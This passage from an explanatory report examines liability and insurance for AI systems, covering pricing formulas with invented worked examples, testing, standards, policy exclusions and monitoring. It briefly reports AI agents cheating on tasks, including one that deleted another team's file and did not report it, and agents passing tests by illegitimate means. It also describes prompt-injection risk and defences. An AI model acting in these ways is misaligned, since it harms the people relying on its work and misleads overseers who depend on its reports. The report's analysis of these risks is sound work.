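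Geistfeld's objection is strongest for common injuries to a product's own users, who pay the higher price. It is weaker for strangers, who may buy nothing from the company that harms them, and for losses that health insurance doesn't cover, such as a destroyed business. These are closer to the harms that worry Weil. Both arguments can be right if strict liability applies to rare, severe harm to outsiders, while everyday injuries still require proof of negligence or a defect. Weil comes close to accepting this division. In their comments, Weil and Arnold say that excessive litigation is least worrying where liability has a clear and rare trigger, and most worrying in fields such as healthcare, where patients are often injured even when doctors are careful.

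Strict liability would still leave some harm uninsured. Weil (2024) notes in *The limits of liability* that nobody could realistically sue over AI-generated election misinformation, and that a court may be unable to collect from a foreign developer with no assets in the victim's country.

### Making one party pay for everything

A legislature could also channel liability, which means making one party pay for an accident whoever caused it and protecting everyone else from lawsuits. Many countries do this for nuclear plants. In the gas explosion, the landlord, the software company and the developer might each have bought $1 million of cover against the same accident, and each would hire lawyers to blame the others. With channelling, one policy would be enough, the neighbour would know whom to sue, and the insurer would no longer have to guess how a court would divide the blame.

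The disadvantage is that the protected companies have less reason to be careful. If the developer had to pay for everything, having a person read urgent messages would not save the landlord any money on claims. The developer might not even know that its model was handling reports of gas leaks. If the landlord had to pay instead, it could have a person read the messages but could not improve the model, and many landlords are too small to pay for the damage from an explosion.

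The Future of Life Institute's bill would put strict liability for catastrophes on developers and exempt deployers from it. Victims could still sue a deployer for negligence, so deployers would keep some reason to take care and some need for insurance. The bill would also void contracts that force others to indemnify a frontier developer. This would protect small companies, but it would also stop the developer from using such a contract to make a careless deployer pay its share. The developer could still charge risky customers more or refuse to serve them, if it could identify them.

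Channelling liability to frontier developers would leave insurers with only a few very large customers. Insurers could not spread the risk as they do among thousands of landlords, and a single claim could exceed many years of premiums from all the developers combined.

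## Measuring and pricing the risk of one deployment

Once the law determines who pays for an accident, an underwriter can try to estimate the likely cost of one deployment. Suppose a loan company uses an AI agent to answer borrowers' questions and change their payment dates, and wants liability insurance for the agent's mistakes. (The company, its figures and the other worked examples below are invented.) The underwriter needs to know what the agent can do, how often it makes mistakes, what they cost and how much work it does.

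Most insurers don't yet assess the AI system they are covering. In Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, the consultant Joerg Proeve writes that technology companies can buy standard professional cover with an AI clause added, at a price that depends on revenue, headcount, industry and past claims. A few firms, including Munich Re, Armilla and AIUC, do assess the system itself. Proeve calls the total premium for dedicated AI liability cover "immaterial".

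### What the underwriter asks

Trout and colleagues list the questions an underwriter should add to the usual ones about revenue and customers. Does the agent deal with the public or only with staff? Does it recommend actions or carry them out? How often does a person check its work? Does it work alone or with other agents, and how open-ended is its job? The loan company's agent has a narrow job, but it talks to the public and changes accounts without human approval.

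Permissions matter because an attacker can hide instructions in text that an agent reads, which is called prompt injection. Under a rule of thumb called the "rule of two", an agent should do at most two of three things: read material from outsiders, see private data, and send messages out or make important changes. The loan company's agent does all three, so a malicious message could in principle make it reveal or alter someone's account. The agent would satisfy the rule if an employee had to approve each message and change.

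Staff approval of an agent's actions offers little protection if the staff approve everything. Trout and colleagues suggest asking how often reviewers override the agent. They also think some of the most useful information is about the people in charge, such as whether the person responsible for AI risk can explain the main safeguards. The underwriter should ask for records too, including test results, past incidents and proof that the company can return to an earlier version of the agent.

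An insurer can't find out most of this from outside. Cyber insurers can scan a customer's network over the internet, but Proeve points out that an insurer can't learn from a public chatbot what the agent behind it may approve or which data it can reach. Customers may refuse to let the insurer inspect their systems because they fear it will use what it finds to dispute a claim. Insurers also have a reason not to look, since one that finds a weakness and does nothing about it may be sued.

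### From errors to a premium

Trout and colleagues offer a schematic formula for the price:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the average cost of an incident, probability is the chance of an incident each time the agent is used, and exposure is how much the agent is used. Their product is the expected loss. The next two terms adjust for the system's design and the industry it works in. The accumulation term adds a charge, called a loading, for the risk that one fault affects many customers at once.

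The loan company's agent handles 2 million conversations a year and makes a harmful error in 4 of every 10,000. Two percent of those errors lead to a claim, and the average claim costs the insurer $12,000.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful errors a year | 2,000,000 × 0.0004 | 800 |
| Claims a year | 800 × 2% | 16 |
| Expected losses | 16 × $12,000 | $192,000 |
| With a 25% accumulation loading | $192,000 × 1.25 | $240,000 |
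| Premium | $240,000 ÷ 0.6 | $400,000 |

The last step divides by 0.6 because 40 percent of the premium goes to expenses and profit. The published formula mentions only profit, but the premium must also pay for commissions, staff and testing. The calculation leaves the system and sector terms at 1 because the error rate and claim cost already describe this agent in this industry, so adding a surcharge for financial services would count the same risk twice.

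A safeguard that halved the errors would halve every later line of the table, so the premium would fall to $200,000. The company would gain by buying any such safeguard that cost less than $200,000 a year. This assumes the insurer's expenses and profit halve too. If they stayed at $160,000, the premium would fall only to $280,000, saving the company $120,000.

In the example, 784 of the 800 harmful errors never lead to a claim, so they add nothing to the premium. The company could save the same $200,000 without making borrowers any safer, by making it so tedious to complain that only 1 percent of the errors led to claims.

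Because the formula multiplies its terms, mistakes in them multiply. If the error rate, the share of errors that become claims and the average claim were each really twice the underwriter's estimate, the right premium would be $3.2 million.

### What tests can measure

A new agent has no claims history, so Trout and colleagues propose estimating its error rate by testing. They describe four kinds of test:

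- Benchmarks are standard sets of tasks that allow comparison between models. They help an underwriter sort applicants, but reveal less about any particular deployment.
- Performance evaluations imitate the agent's actual job. For the loan company, that means realistic questions from borrowers.
- Red teaming looks for the worst the agent will do under attack, such as revealing another borrower's debts.
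- Chaos testing introduces a fault on purpose, for example by feeding false data to one of several connected agents, to see whether the others catch it or pass it on.

Performance evaluations supply the probability in the formula. Rare errors take many tests to measure. An agent that fails 4 times in 10,000 has only about a 5 percent chance of passing 7,500 tests without a failure. So if an agent passes all 7,500, the underwriter can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below 4 in 10,000. If it fails once, the underwriter would need about 12,000 tests in total to have the same confidence.

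This gives a ceiling on the error rate, and the true rate could be far lower. Estimating a rate of about 4 in 10,000 to within 25 percent would take roughly 150,000 tests. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that a safeguard had halved the rate, the insurer would need about 120,000 tests with the safeguard and as many without it. The tests must also vary the way real conversations do, because asking the same question 7,500 times shows very little about the error rate across other questions.

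Running that many conversations is cheap, but the answers also need grading. A person who spent two minutes on each of 240,000 answers would need 8,000 hours. An AI grader is faster, but if it wrongly flagged one in 1,000 good answers, it would report seven or eight false failures in 7,500 tests, compared with three real ones. People could recheck the flagged answers, but that would not find the failures the grader missed.

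Testing is less useful for estimating how much a claim will cost. Red teaming can help set an upper bound by showing how much damage an agent could do. For ordinary claims, Trout and colleagues suggest using the cost of similar mistakes by people, since a chatbot that copies copyrighted text creates much the same legal risk as an employee who does. The share of errors that lead to claims is harder to estimate, because it depends on whether victims notice the error, find a lawyer and have a good case.

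### Charging by use

Revenue is a poor measure of how much an agent does. Two loan companies with the same revenue could have very different risks if one lets its agent handle every customer and the other uses it to summarise internal documents. Trout and colleagues would rather measure use directly, for instance by counting requests to the model. The loan company's $400,000 premium for 2 million conversations works out to 20 cents per conversation. If traffic doubled during the year, expected losses would rise to $384,000, and a fixed premium would no longer cover both those losses and the insurer's expenses.

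Insurers have started to price coverage for machines by use, as PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026) describes. Conversations vary more than miles do, since one borrower may ask for the office address and the next may want to reschedule a mortgage. An insurer could charge more for conversations in which the agent changes an account.

Incident counts should also be read against usage. Trout and colleagues present an AIUC analysis of public data in which, from 2023 to 2025, an index of AI incidents grew by about 100 percent a year while an index of use grew by about 350 percent a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80 percent over the period. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are too noisy and cover too short a time for firm conclusions. The incident index also does not measure the size of losses, which they expect to grow.

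### Safeguards and shared faults

Underwriters can give discounts for safeguards even when they can't test every one, as cyber and nuclear insurers do. The discount should reflect how the safeguard works. Some defences against prompt injection try to recognise suspicious text, and an inventive attacker may get past them. Another defence, CaMeL, keeps the agent's instructions separate from the data the agent reads, which guarantees protection against some attacks. Trout and colleagues think defences like CaMeL deserve a larger discount, although a low-stakes deployment may not need one.

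The accumulation loading depends on the other policies an insurer has sold. Suppose an insurer covers 100 loan companies like this one, all using the same model, and each year there is a 5 percent chance that a bad update multiplies their errors by six for the whole year. This adds 25 percent to expected losses, which is the loading in the example. The loading brings in $4.8 million a year from the 100 customers, but a bad update would cost an extra $96 million. If it came in the second year, the insurer would have collected only $9.6 million in loading, a tenth of the extra cost.

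So a loading that is right on average can still bankrupt the insurer, and selling more policies to users of the same model doesn't help. The insurer also needs capital, reinsurance or policy terms that cap its share of such a loss. Trout and colleagues think accumulation risk from AI is still low or manageable through exclusions, but expect that to change quickly. Nobody knows how to estimate the probability that the example sets at 5 percent.

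### Public scores for models

Underwriters can get some information about the underlying model without testing it themselves. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of the company's own safety tests. One test measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up storage space. It deleted a large file another team was using and finished without reporting it.

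| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

An underwriter could reasonably ask more questions of an applicant whose agent runs on one of the last two models. But putting these rates into the formula would be a mistake, because the scenarios give agents chances to cheat, and a borrower asking about a late fee rarely does. The margins of error are also wide. The range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so the test can't separate models near the top of the table, let alone measure an error rate of 4 in 10,000.

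The ranking of models also changes with the risk. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest against prompt injection, so a loan company worried about attackers might choose a different model from one worried about shortcuts. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

### Standards as evidence

A certificate could save the underwriter some of this work. Trout and colleagues compare four standards for managing AI risk. They say they compared the standards' published texts on the same points. One of the standards, AIUC-1, belongs to AIUC, the lead author's employer.

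| Standard | Publisher | Certificate? | Required test scores? | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 | International Organization for Standardization | Yes | No | Probably every five years |
| AI Risk Management Framework | US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | No | No | Every few years |
| STAR for AI | Cloud Security Alliance | Yes | No | Unknown |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC | Yes | Yes | Quarterly |

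The four frameworks differ in how specifically they address AI systems inventing facts. ISO 42001 doesn't mention the problem and only tells organisations to define how they will check their systems. The NIST framework names it and recommends ways to measure and reduce it. STAR for AI concentrates on cybersecurity and covers invented facts only under a general control on checking outputs. AIUC-1 prescribes specific safeguards, such as showing users the source of an answer, and requires the agent to pass an outside test.

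Each helps the insurer set a different part of the price. An ISO 42001 certificate is evidence that the loan company has a process for managing AI, which might justify a modest discount, but the underwriter can learn little from it about the company's error rate. The underwriter can learn more from STAR for AI about the chance of a leak or break-in. The NIST framework has no certificate, so the insurer would have to check the company's compliance itself. But Trout and colleagues expect American courts to refer to the framework when deciding what counts as reasonable care, so following it may help the company win lawsuits, which would lower the cost of claims without changing how often the agent errs.

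AIUC-1 comes closest to supplying a number for the formula, because its tests run every quarter. The underwriter would need the scores and the test questions, since a pass doesn't show how far the error rate is below the limit. AIUC also arranges insurance for the agents it certifies, which the insurer Beazley issues, and Proeve argues that an evaluator in the insurance business can't supply independent evidence. Proeve has also seen no public demonstration that a test result predicts how often claims occur and what they cost. This objection, from the Insurance Thought Leadership article, is the stronger one and applies to every score and certificate here.

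### Pricing from an agent's own records

A different approach starts from the trace, a log of what the agent did. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* prices each job from the customer, the task and the trace together, because deleting a file may be harmless on a test system but ruinous at a bank.

The method first sorts the agent's actions into types, such as reading, writing, paying or deleting. It scores each action on five features: whether anyone can undo it, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, how late it comes in the job, and how clearly a loss could be traced to the agent. The first feature multiplies the others, so an action that only reads data scores zero. The method then combines the scores with the customer's assets and the policy's terms to estimate the insurer's expected loss, which fixed rules calculate without asking another AI model for its opinion. The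 premium is

P = (1 + θ) × E[L] + λ × CVaR₉₅(L)

where E[L] is the expected loss, θ is a percentage added for costs and profit, and CVaR₉₅ is the average of the worst 5 percent of losses. The insurer chooses λ, which sets how much it charges for the danger of a very bad result.

The researchers simulated 25,000 jobs. When every customer of the same AI product paid the same price, that price differed from the loss by an average of $17,700 a job. Pricing from traces reduced the average difference to $569. Under the single price, customers with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 a job. These overpayments subsidised financial companies and eventually drove the safer customers away.

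The $569 result mostly shows that the method can reproduce the researchers' own rules, because those rules, not insurers' claims, determined the size of the losses. An expert review accepted 295 of 300 labels produced by the rules, but the paper acknowledges that this doesn't confirm the dollar amounts. Predicting real failures was harder. On 5,000 real coding jobs, the score ranked a failed job as riskier than a successful one about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 68 percent for a less transparent machine-learning model.

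In a test on 1,000 real coding traces with simulated losses, the method paused a job for review whenever the expected saving exceeded the cost of the review. This cut the average of the worst 5 percent of losses by 72 percent. The method sent 19 percent of jobs to review, while a panel of AI reviewers had to check 51 percent to achieve the same protection. More accurate premiums alone did not change those losses.

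The method works only for agents with a fixed job and limited permissions, because an insurer needs comparable histories to learn from. It would work for the loan company's agent but not for a general assistant that takes on any task. The loan company would also have to give the insurer detailed logs of its customers' affairs, and it may refuse.

### Moving from tests to claims

As claims come in, they should gradually replace the test results. Insurers do this with credibility weighting, which averages the original estimate and the customer's claims record, and gives the record more weight as it grows. The weight on the record is n ÷ (n + k), where n is the number of years in the record and k is the number of years of claims the underwriter thinks the tests are worth.

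Suppose the underwriter trusts the tests as much as three years of claims. The tests predicted 16 claims a year, but the loan company had 24 in its first year. If the prediction were right, chance alone would produce 24 or more claims in about one year in 27, so the underwriter should take the result seriously but not rely on it completely. The underwriter gives the first year's record a weight of one quarter, which raises the estimate to 18 claims a year and the premium from $400,000 to $450,000. If the company still averaged 24 claims a year after three years, the weight would be one half and the estimate would be 20.

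The method works less well for small customers. A company with 20,000 conversations a year would expect one claim every six years, so the insurer could learn almost nothing from that company's own record and would have to group it with similar companies. Lawsuits also take time, so mistakes made in the first year may still lead to claims in the third.

Driverless cars show how such a record grows. The reinsurer Swiss Re and the robotaxi company Waymo have twice compared claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers in the same areas. Waymo (2023) announced that the first study, which covered 3.8 million driverless miles in San Francisco and Phoenix, found no injury claims. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) reports 0.78 property damage claims per million miles for Waymo, compared with 3.26 for human drivers. It also notes that Swiss Re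 had to estimate how far the human drivers had driven, which weakens the comparison.

The second study, *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* by Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, covered 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo vehicles. It found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than for human drivers. According to counts quoted by Human Progress, Waymo had nine property damage claims where human drivers would have had 78, and two injury claims where they would have had 26. Compared with newer human-driven cars with features such as automatic emergency braking, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent.

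Two injury claims are too few for a precise estimate. Even if the expected figure of 26 is exactly right, chance alone gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 72 to 99 percent fewer injury claims. Both claims were still open, so their final cost was unknown. Waymo also took part in the research and benefits from the result.

In July 2026, the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published a more independent study. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 percent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The study counted crashes, not claims, so its percentage isn't directly comparable with Swiss Re's. The advantage did not carry over in the same way to Austin, according to the headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You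 Reach Austin* (2026), so an insurer couldn't safely apply one city's price to another.

Waymo had passed 200 million driverless miles by February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Even so, the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies, a trade group, wants more credible data on how often losses occur, what causes them, and what injuries and repairs cost before its members price automated miles differently (Washington, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, 2026). Most AI deployers have far less data than Waymo. They may not even have a human baseline for comparison, because few companies recorded how often their staff gave customers wrong answers.

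### When tests and claims mislead

Tests can make an agent look better than it is. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that current evaluation methods "were not designed for underwriting", as Proeve reports, because losses happen in use, not in tests. Agents also sometimes pass tests by means that wouldn't work in real life. NIST reviewed past test records and found agents solving tasks with information they wouldn't have had in a realistic setting. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an automated monitor to catch models breaking the rules of its tests, and describes its reported rates of rule-breaking as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases.

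The loan company's insurer can reduce this problem by testing on a random sample of past conversations, with the names removed, and by checking a sample of live answers after launch. It can also charge for the remaining uncertainty. If it thinks the live error rate could be from one to three times the tested rate, and twice on average, the premium should be $800,000. A company that finds this too expensive would have a reason to let the insurer examine its agent more closely.

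A more basic problem is that the agent may change after the insurer sets the price. Suppose the company switches to a new model in July and the error rate doubles. The year's errors rise from 800 to 1,200 and expected losses from $192,000 to $288,000, which is $48,000 more than the premium set aside for losses. Tests run in January can't detect a change made in July, so the insurer would have to retest during the policy or charge in advance for the chance of a bad update.

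Trout and colleagues argue that AI changes too fast for insurers to rely on past losses alone, noting that the length of task an agent can complete on its own doubles about every four months. This is a good reason to distrust old error rates, and an underwriter using credibility weighting should give past claims less weight whenever the company replaces its model. But the other numbers in the formula change more slowly. A wrongly reported missed payment does a borrower the same damage whichever model caused it, and courts are slow to change how they value that damage. Records of what claims cost should therefore stay useful for years, as long as the agent keeps the same job. If the company also let the agent approve loans, the insurer would need new estimates of both the error rate and the cost.

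## Writing the policy and checking the system while it is insured

The estimate of 16 claims a year for the loan company's agent is useful only if the policy makes clear which of those claims the insurer must pay. Most policies leave this unclear. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' wording still didn't mention AI in September 2026. Such a policy may still cover a loss that AI caused, which the industry calls silent cover. Affirmative cover names AI losses and states the terms on which the insurer pays them.

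### Cover in late 2026

Three common kinds of policy might pay for an AI system's mistake. General liability insurance covers bodily injury, property damage and some other harms, including defamation. Professional insurance, also called errors and omissions, covers financial losses from bad advice or faulty services. Cyber insurance mainly covers break-ins and leaked data.

Which policy pays usually depends on what the victim alleges, not on the technology, according to the law firm Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?*. If a hiring tool rejects applicants unfairly, the claim belongs under a policy for employment disputes. If staff paste customers' records into a public chatbot, the claim may belong under cyber insurance. Cyber policies are the most stable source of cover for now, but Gallagher Re reports that they generally cover attacks that use AI, not defamation by a company's own AI. It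 adds that professional cover for technology firms protects those who sell AI tools more than those who deploy them. Insurers are narrowing each kind of policy separately, so a loss can end up covered by none of them.

Lloyd's of London faced a similar problem with hacking. In July 2019 it ordered insurers in its market to state in every policy whether they covered cyber losses, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026). Trout and colleagues want regulators to set a similar deadline for AI. That may be harder to carry out because, as Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI* points out, a hack is a distinct event, whereas an AI system's output becomes part of the company's own advice, messages and hiring decisions.

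Insurers have started to end silent cover themselves, mostly by excluding AI. In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office, the part of the data company Verisk that drafts standard wording for American insurers, published optional AI exclusions that insurers could use from January 2026. A year later the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage had found 4,078 state-level filings of AI exclusions, 2,369 of them in force (Rosanes 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). By April 2026, AIG, Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and W. R. Berkley had all filed the standard forms or their own versions (Rosanes 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*).

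These figures count filings, which let an insurer use an exclusion but don't show how many customers' policies include it. Joe Lam, who helped write the standard forms at Verisk, did not know in July how many insurers had adopted them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). The count also leaves out surplus lines insurers, which cover unusual risks with far less review of their forms.

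Affirmative cover is growing from a small base. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, list 14 products, including these:

| Seller | What the product covers | Launch |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | A vendor's guarantee of its model's performance | 2018 |
| Armilla | Liability for AI errors, up to $25 million | April 2025 |
| AIUC | Liability for AI agents, up to $50 million | July 2025 |
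| Coalition | The cost of responding to a deepfake | December 2025 |
| Testudo | Liability for generative AI | January 2026 |
| HSB | AI liability for small businesses | March 2026 |

The list relies on sellers' public statements, and Leung and colleagues warn that the contracts may provide less than those statements suggest. Trout and colleagues put the highest limits at $50 million, which they consider ten to a hundred times too low for the largest deployments. Nobody publishes total premiums for the market. Trout and colleagues suggest that American regulators make insurers report AI policies, premiums and losses separately, as they already do for cyber insurance.

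The products also differ in how much they could influence a deployer. AIUC ties its cover to a standard that requires quarterly tests. Testudo promised before its launch not to carry out "invasive, time-consuming audits", according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Testudo planned to insure companies that use AI bought from others, but not developers or firms that customise a model.

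### What the standard exclusions remove

The broadest of the standard forms, CG 40 47, removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. CG 35 08 applies to a separate type of policy that covers injuries and damage from products and finished work.

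Suppose a furniture company asks a chatbot how thick a shelf bracket must be. An engineer doesn't notice that the answer is wrong, and a shelf falls on a customer. The engineer's carelessness helped cause the injury, which the general policy would normally cover. But the broker Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* warns that the CG 40 47 exclusion may apply even when AI is only one contributing factor. A builder who used AI for a single cost estimate could lose cover for a later claim if the estimate contributed to it.

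No leading court decision yet interprets these forms. American courts usually read exclusions narrowly and make the insurer prove that one applies, but courts in New York and Texas have read "arising out of" broadly, asking only whether the loss would have happened without the excluded cause. On that reading, the furniture company would probably lose its cover. It would stay covered if the chatbot had only written the assembly leaflet and the leaflet was correct. The case is hard if the engineer might have chosen the same thickness without the chatbot's help, because nobody can rerun the design to find out.

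The definition of generative AI is also broad. It covers any machine-based learning system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". A general-purpose model has that ability even when a company uses it for a job that involves no writing, as many do. The landlord's agent that filed a gas leak as a cleaning request only sorted messages, but the model behind it could also write text. An insurer could therefore refuse to pay the injured neighbour's $900,000 claim against the landlord.

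Other systems are harder to classify. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons 2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system that passes thousands of defective products before anyone notices. The system writes no text, but a court could decide that its "pass" result is a response.

If a shop's chatbot defames a rival by telling a customer that the rival sells stolen goods, both CG 40 47 and CG 40 48 remove the cover. None of the forms would affect Moffatt's claim against Air Canada, because general liability policies don't normally cover purely financial losses like his.

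| Claim | CG 40 47 | CG 40 48 | CG 35 08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's error makes a shelf bracket fail and injures a customer | Probably excluded | Still covered | Probably excluded |
| A chatbot falsely accuses a rival of selling stolen goods | Excluded | Excluded | Never covered |
| A chatbot misstates an airline's refund rules | Never covered | Never covered | Never covered |

W. R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion goes much further. Berkley wrote it for directors' and officers', professional and fiduciary policies, which do cover financial losses. It applies to the use of AI "by any person or entity", not just the policyholder, and to a company's failure to recognise content that someone else made with AI. An accountant who never uses AI but pays a client's money to a fraudster using a cloned voice could lose cover. In *AI and Policy Wordings*, Hopkins (2026) showed Lloyd's insurers a longer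 version of such a clause that also excludes promises made by a chatbot, and so would exclude Air Canada's loss.

Berkley's exclusion defines AI as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. That could include a spam filter or a credit-scoring system. *The AI Coverage Gap*, by the law firm Lathrop GPM, adds that even a company's statements to investors about its AI strategy could trigger this kind of exclusion.

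### Defining the system and the loss

Someone drafting affirmative cover has to decide which system it applies to. A broad definition of AI helps the customer in affirmative cover but hurts it in an exclusion, so a company with both should compare the two definitions. If its professional policy excludes all AI and its AI policy covers only generative AI, neither will pay when a conventional credit-scoring model makes a mistake.

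Trout and colleagues think affirmative cover should distinguish systems that answer questions from agents that act. A policy for the loan company could name the agent, its job and the changes it may make to accounts. If it also named the exact model version, an automatic update could end the company's cover overnight, but without the version, the insurer would be responsible for a model it had never tested. A reasonable compromise would be to cover each new version for 30 days while the insurer tests it.

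The policy must also specify which event triggers payment. Munich Re backs a promise about performance, so it pays if the model falls below an agreed standard. The parties can measure that, but a model that meets the standard can still cause a victim serious loss. Under a liability policy, the insurer pays when the company is legally responsible, which protects the company better but leaves more room for dispute.

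An occurrence policy covers injuries that happen during the policy year, even if the victim sues later, while a claims-made policy, like Testudo's, covers lawsuits brought during the year. Suppose the loan company's agent makes an error that harms a borrower in 2026, the insurer adds an AI exclusion in 2027, and the borrower sues in 2028. An occurrence policy from 2026 would still pay, but a claims-made policy would pay only if the company had reported the problem before the exclusion took effect. Because claims-made cover lets insurers leave the market quickly, they can offer it more easily for new risks, but customers can depend on it less.

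### A thousand errors or one loss

An AI system can repeat one mistake many times before anyone notices. An aggregation clause decides whether the resulting claims count as one loss or as many. The choice can help either side. Suppose the loan company's policy has a deductible of $10,000 for each loss, a limit of $1 million for each loss and a limit of $5 million for the year. (These figures are invented.)

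| What the agent's error costs borrowers | Insurer pays if each claim is a separate loss | Insurer pays if all claims are one loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 borrowers lose $650 each | $0 | $1 million |
| 10 borrowers lose $400,000 each | $3.9 million | $1 million |

In the first case, every claim is smaller than the deductible, so the company has no cover unless it can combine them. In the second, combining the claims costs the company $2.9 million.

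Courts traditionally decide whether to treat several events as one by looking at how close they were in time and place. This can be difficult even for physical events such as the attacks on the Twin Towers, where billions of dollars depended on whether they were one event or two. Time and place are little help for an AI system, since the same bad data could mislead borrowers in 40 states over six months. Trout and colleagues suggest naming the common factor in the contract, for instance by stating whether similar errors from one faulty dataset count as one loss.

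The clause also affects both the company's and the insurer's incentives once the company finds the error. If all the claims are one loss and have already used up the $1 million limit, the company pays for every further mistake itself and has a strong reason to switch the agent off, but the insurer no longer saves money by helping. If each claim is a separate loss, the insurer has a reason to help stop the errors until its payments reach the yearly limit.

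### Excluding faults in the underlying model

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI supply more than 80 percent of the models that businesses build on. To limit the accumulation risk, Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model, including outages, widespread defects and invented facts. But deployers buy AI cover largely because the model might invent facts, so this exclusion could remove much of the cover they paid for.

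Trout and colleagues also admit that insurers often couldn't enforce the clause without detailed logs. When an agent gives a borrower a false answer, the fault may lie in the model, the company's instructions to it, or an outdated document it used. An investigator could ask the model the same question without the instructions or the document and see whether it makes the same mistake. This would be expensive, and few claims would be large enough to justify it.

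Even perfect logs might not show which claims a bad update caused, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If an update multiplied the loan company's errors by six, the company would have about 96 claims in a year instead of 16, and the update would have caused about 80 of them. A better clause would avoid the question of fault. The insurer could pay all 96 claims but cap its total payments, across all its customers, for any defect that the developer confirms.

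### Conditions and how insurers misuse them

To cover the loan company's agent, the insurer might require a log of every account change, an employee's approval before any change worth more than $500, and new tests every quarter. Cyber insurers' usual conditions, such as multi-factor authentication, may do little here. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) cites Erin Kenneally, whose company supplies underwriters with evidence about AI risk, as saying that standard cyber controls did not help in 92 percent of AI incidents.

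Whether a condition changes a company's behaviour depends on its wording. If the policy requires "appropriate human oversight", the company can't be sure what to do, and after a loss the insurer can argue that the oversight was inadequate. The $500 rule is clear, and the company can program the agent to obey it. Hopkins suggests asking applicants to say who will check the AI's output and what qualifications those people have. An insurer could turn the answer into a condition by specifying the reviewer's job title and which decisions they must review.

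An insurer could also set strict conditions, never check whether they are met, collect premiums for years, and look for a breach only when a customer makes a claim. This would save the insurer money without making anyone safer, because a company that doesn't know it is in breach has no reason to change. Competition makes this worse. Customers compare prices more easily than conditions, so an insurer can offer a low premium and recover the difference by refusing claims.

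English law limits this tactic. Under the Insurance Act 2015, an insurer generally can't refuse a claim over a broken condition if the customer shows that the breach could not have made that loss more likely. If the loan company missed a quarterly security test and the agent then miscalculated a late fee, the insurer would probably still have to pay. Business customers can agree to different terms, however. A policy could also raise the deductible after a breach instead of cancelling the cover. The company would still have a reason to comply, and the victim would be more likely to receive payment.

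### Watching the system during the policy

Trout and colleagues propose starting with a full audit. The insurer would then repeat the technical tests about every quarter and the full audit every year. A company that failed would have time to fix the problems before a second round. If it failed again, it would face a higher premium or lose its cover at renewal. The time between the two rounds is probably the most useful part, because the company learns what is wrong while it can still save money by fixing it.

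To catch changes between tests, the policy could require the loan company to tell the insurer before changing the agent's model, instructions or permissions. But the model's developer may alter it without telling customers, in which case the company couldn't report the change.

Trout and colleagues want insurers to get information directly from model developers and cloud companies. A developer can see which model version a customer uses, whether its safety filters are on, how often they block a request, and how often an agent makes payments or changes records. If an agent insured for customer service began giving financial advice, a summary of its output could reveal this before anyone sued. Such partnerships exist in cyber insurance, but for AI they are mostly a proposal.

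Sharing the loan company's logs with the insurer would reveal customers' debts and the company's business methods. The developer also has a stake in what it discloses, since the loan company or its insurer might later sue it over the same error. Counts would often be enough for monitoring. The insurer needs to know that the agent changed 3,000 accounts last week and that employees approved 2,990 of the changes, but it doesn't need the borrowers' names. The loan company could keep the full conversations and hand over only those involved in a claim.

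### Stopping an incident and finding its cause

When an agent starts to cause harm, quick action can prevent further claims. Cyber insurers run emergency phone lines and send pre-approved lawyers, investigators and public relations firms. Trout and colleagues would copy this for AI, but someone must also be able to isolate the agent or restore an earlier version. Few firms specialise in this yet. An insurer that wants to offer it should arrange access to the customer's system when it sells the policy, because negotiating permission during an emergency would waste hours.

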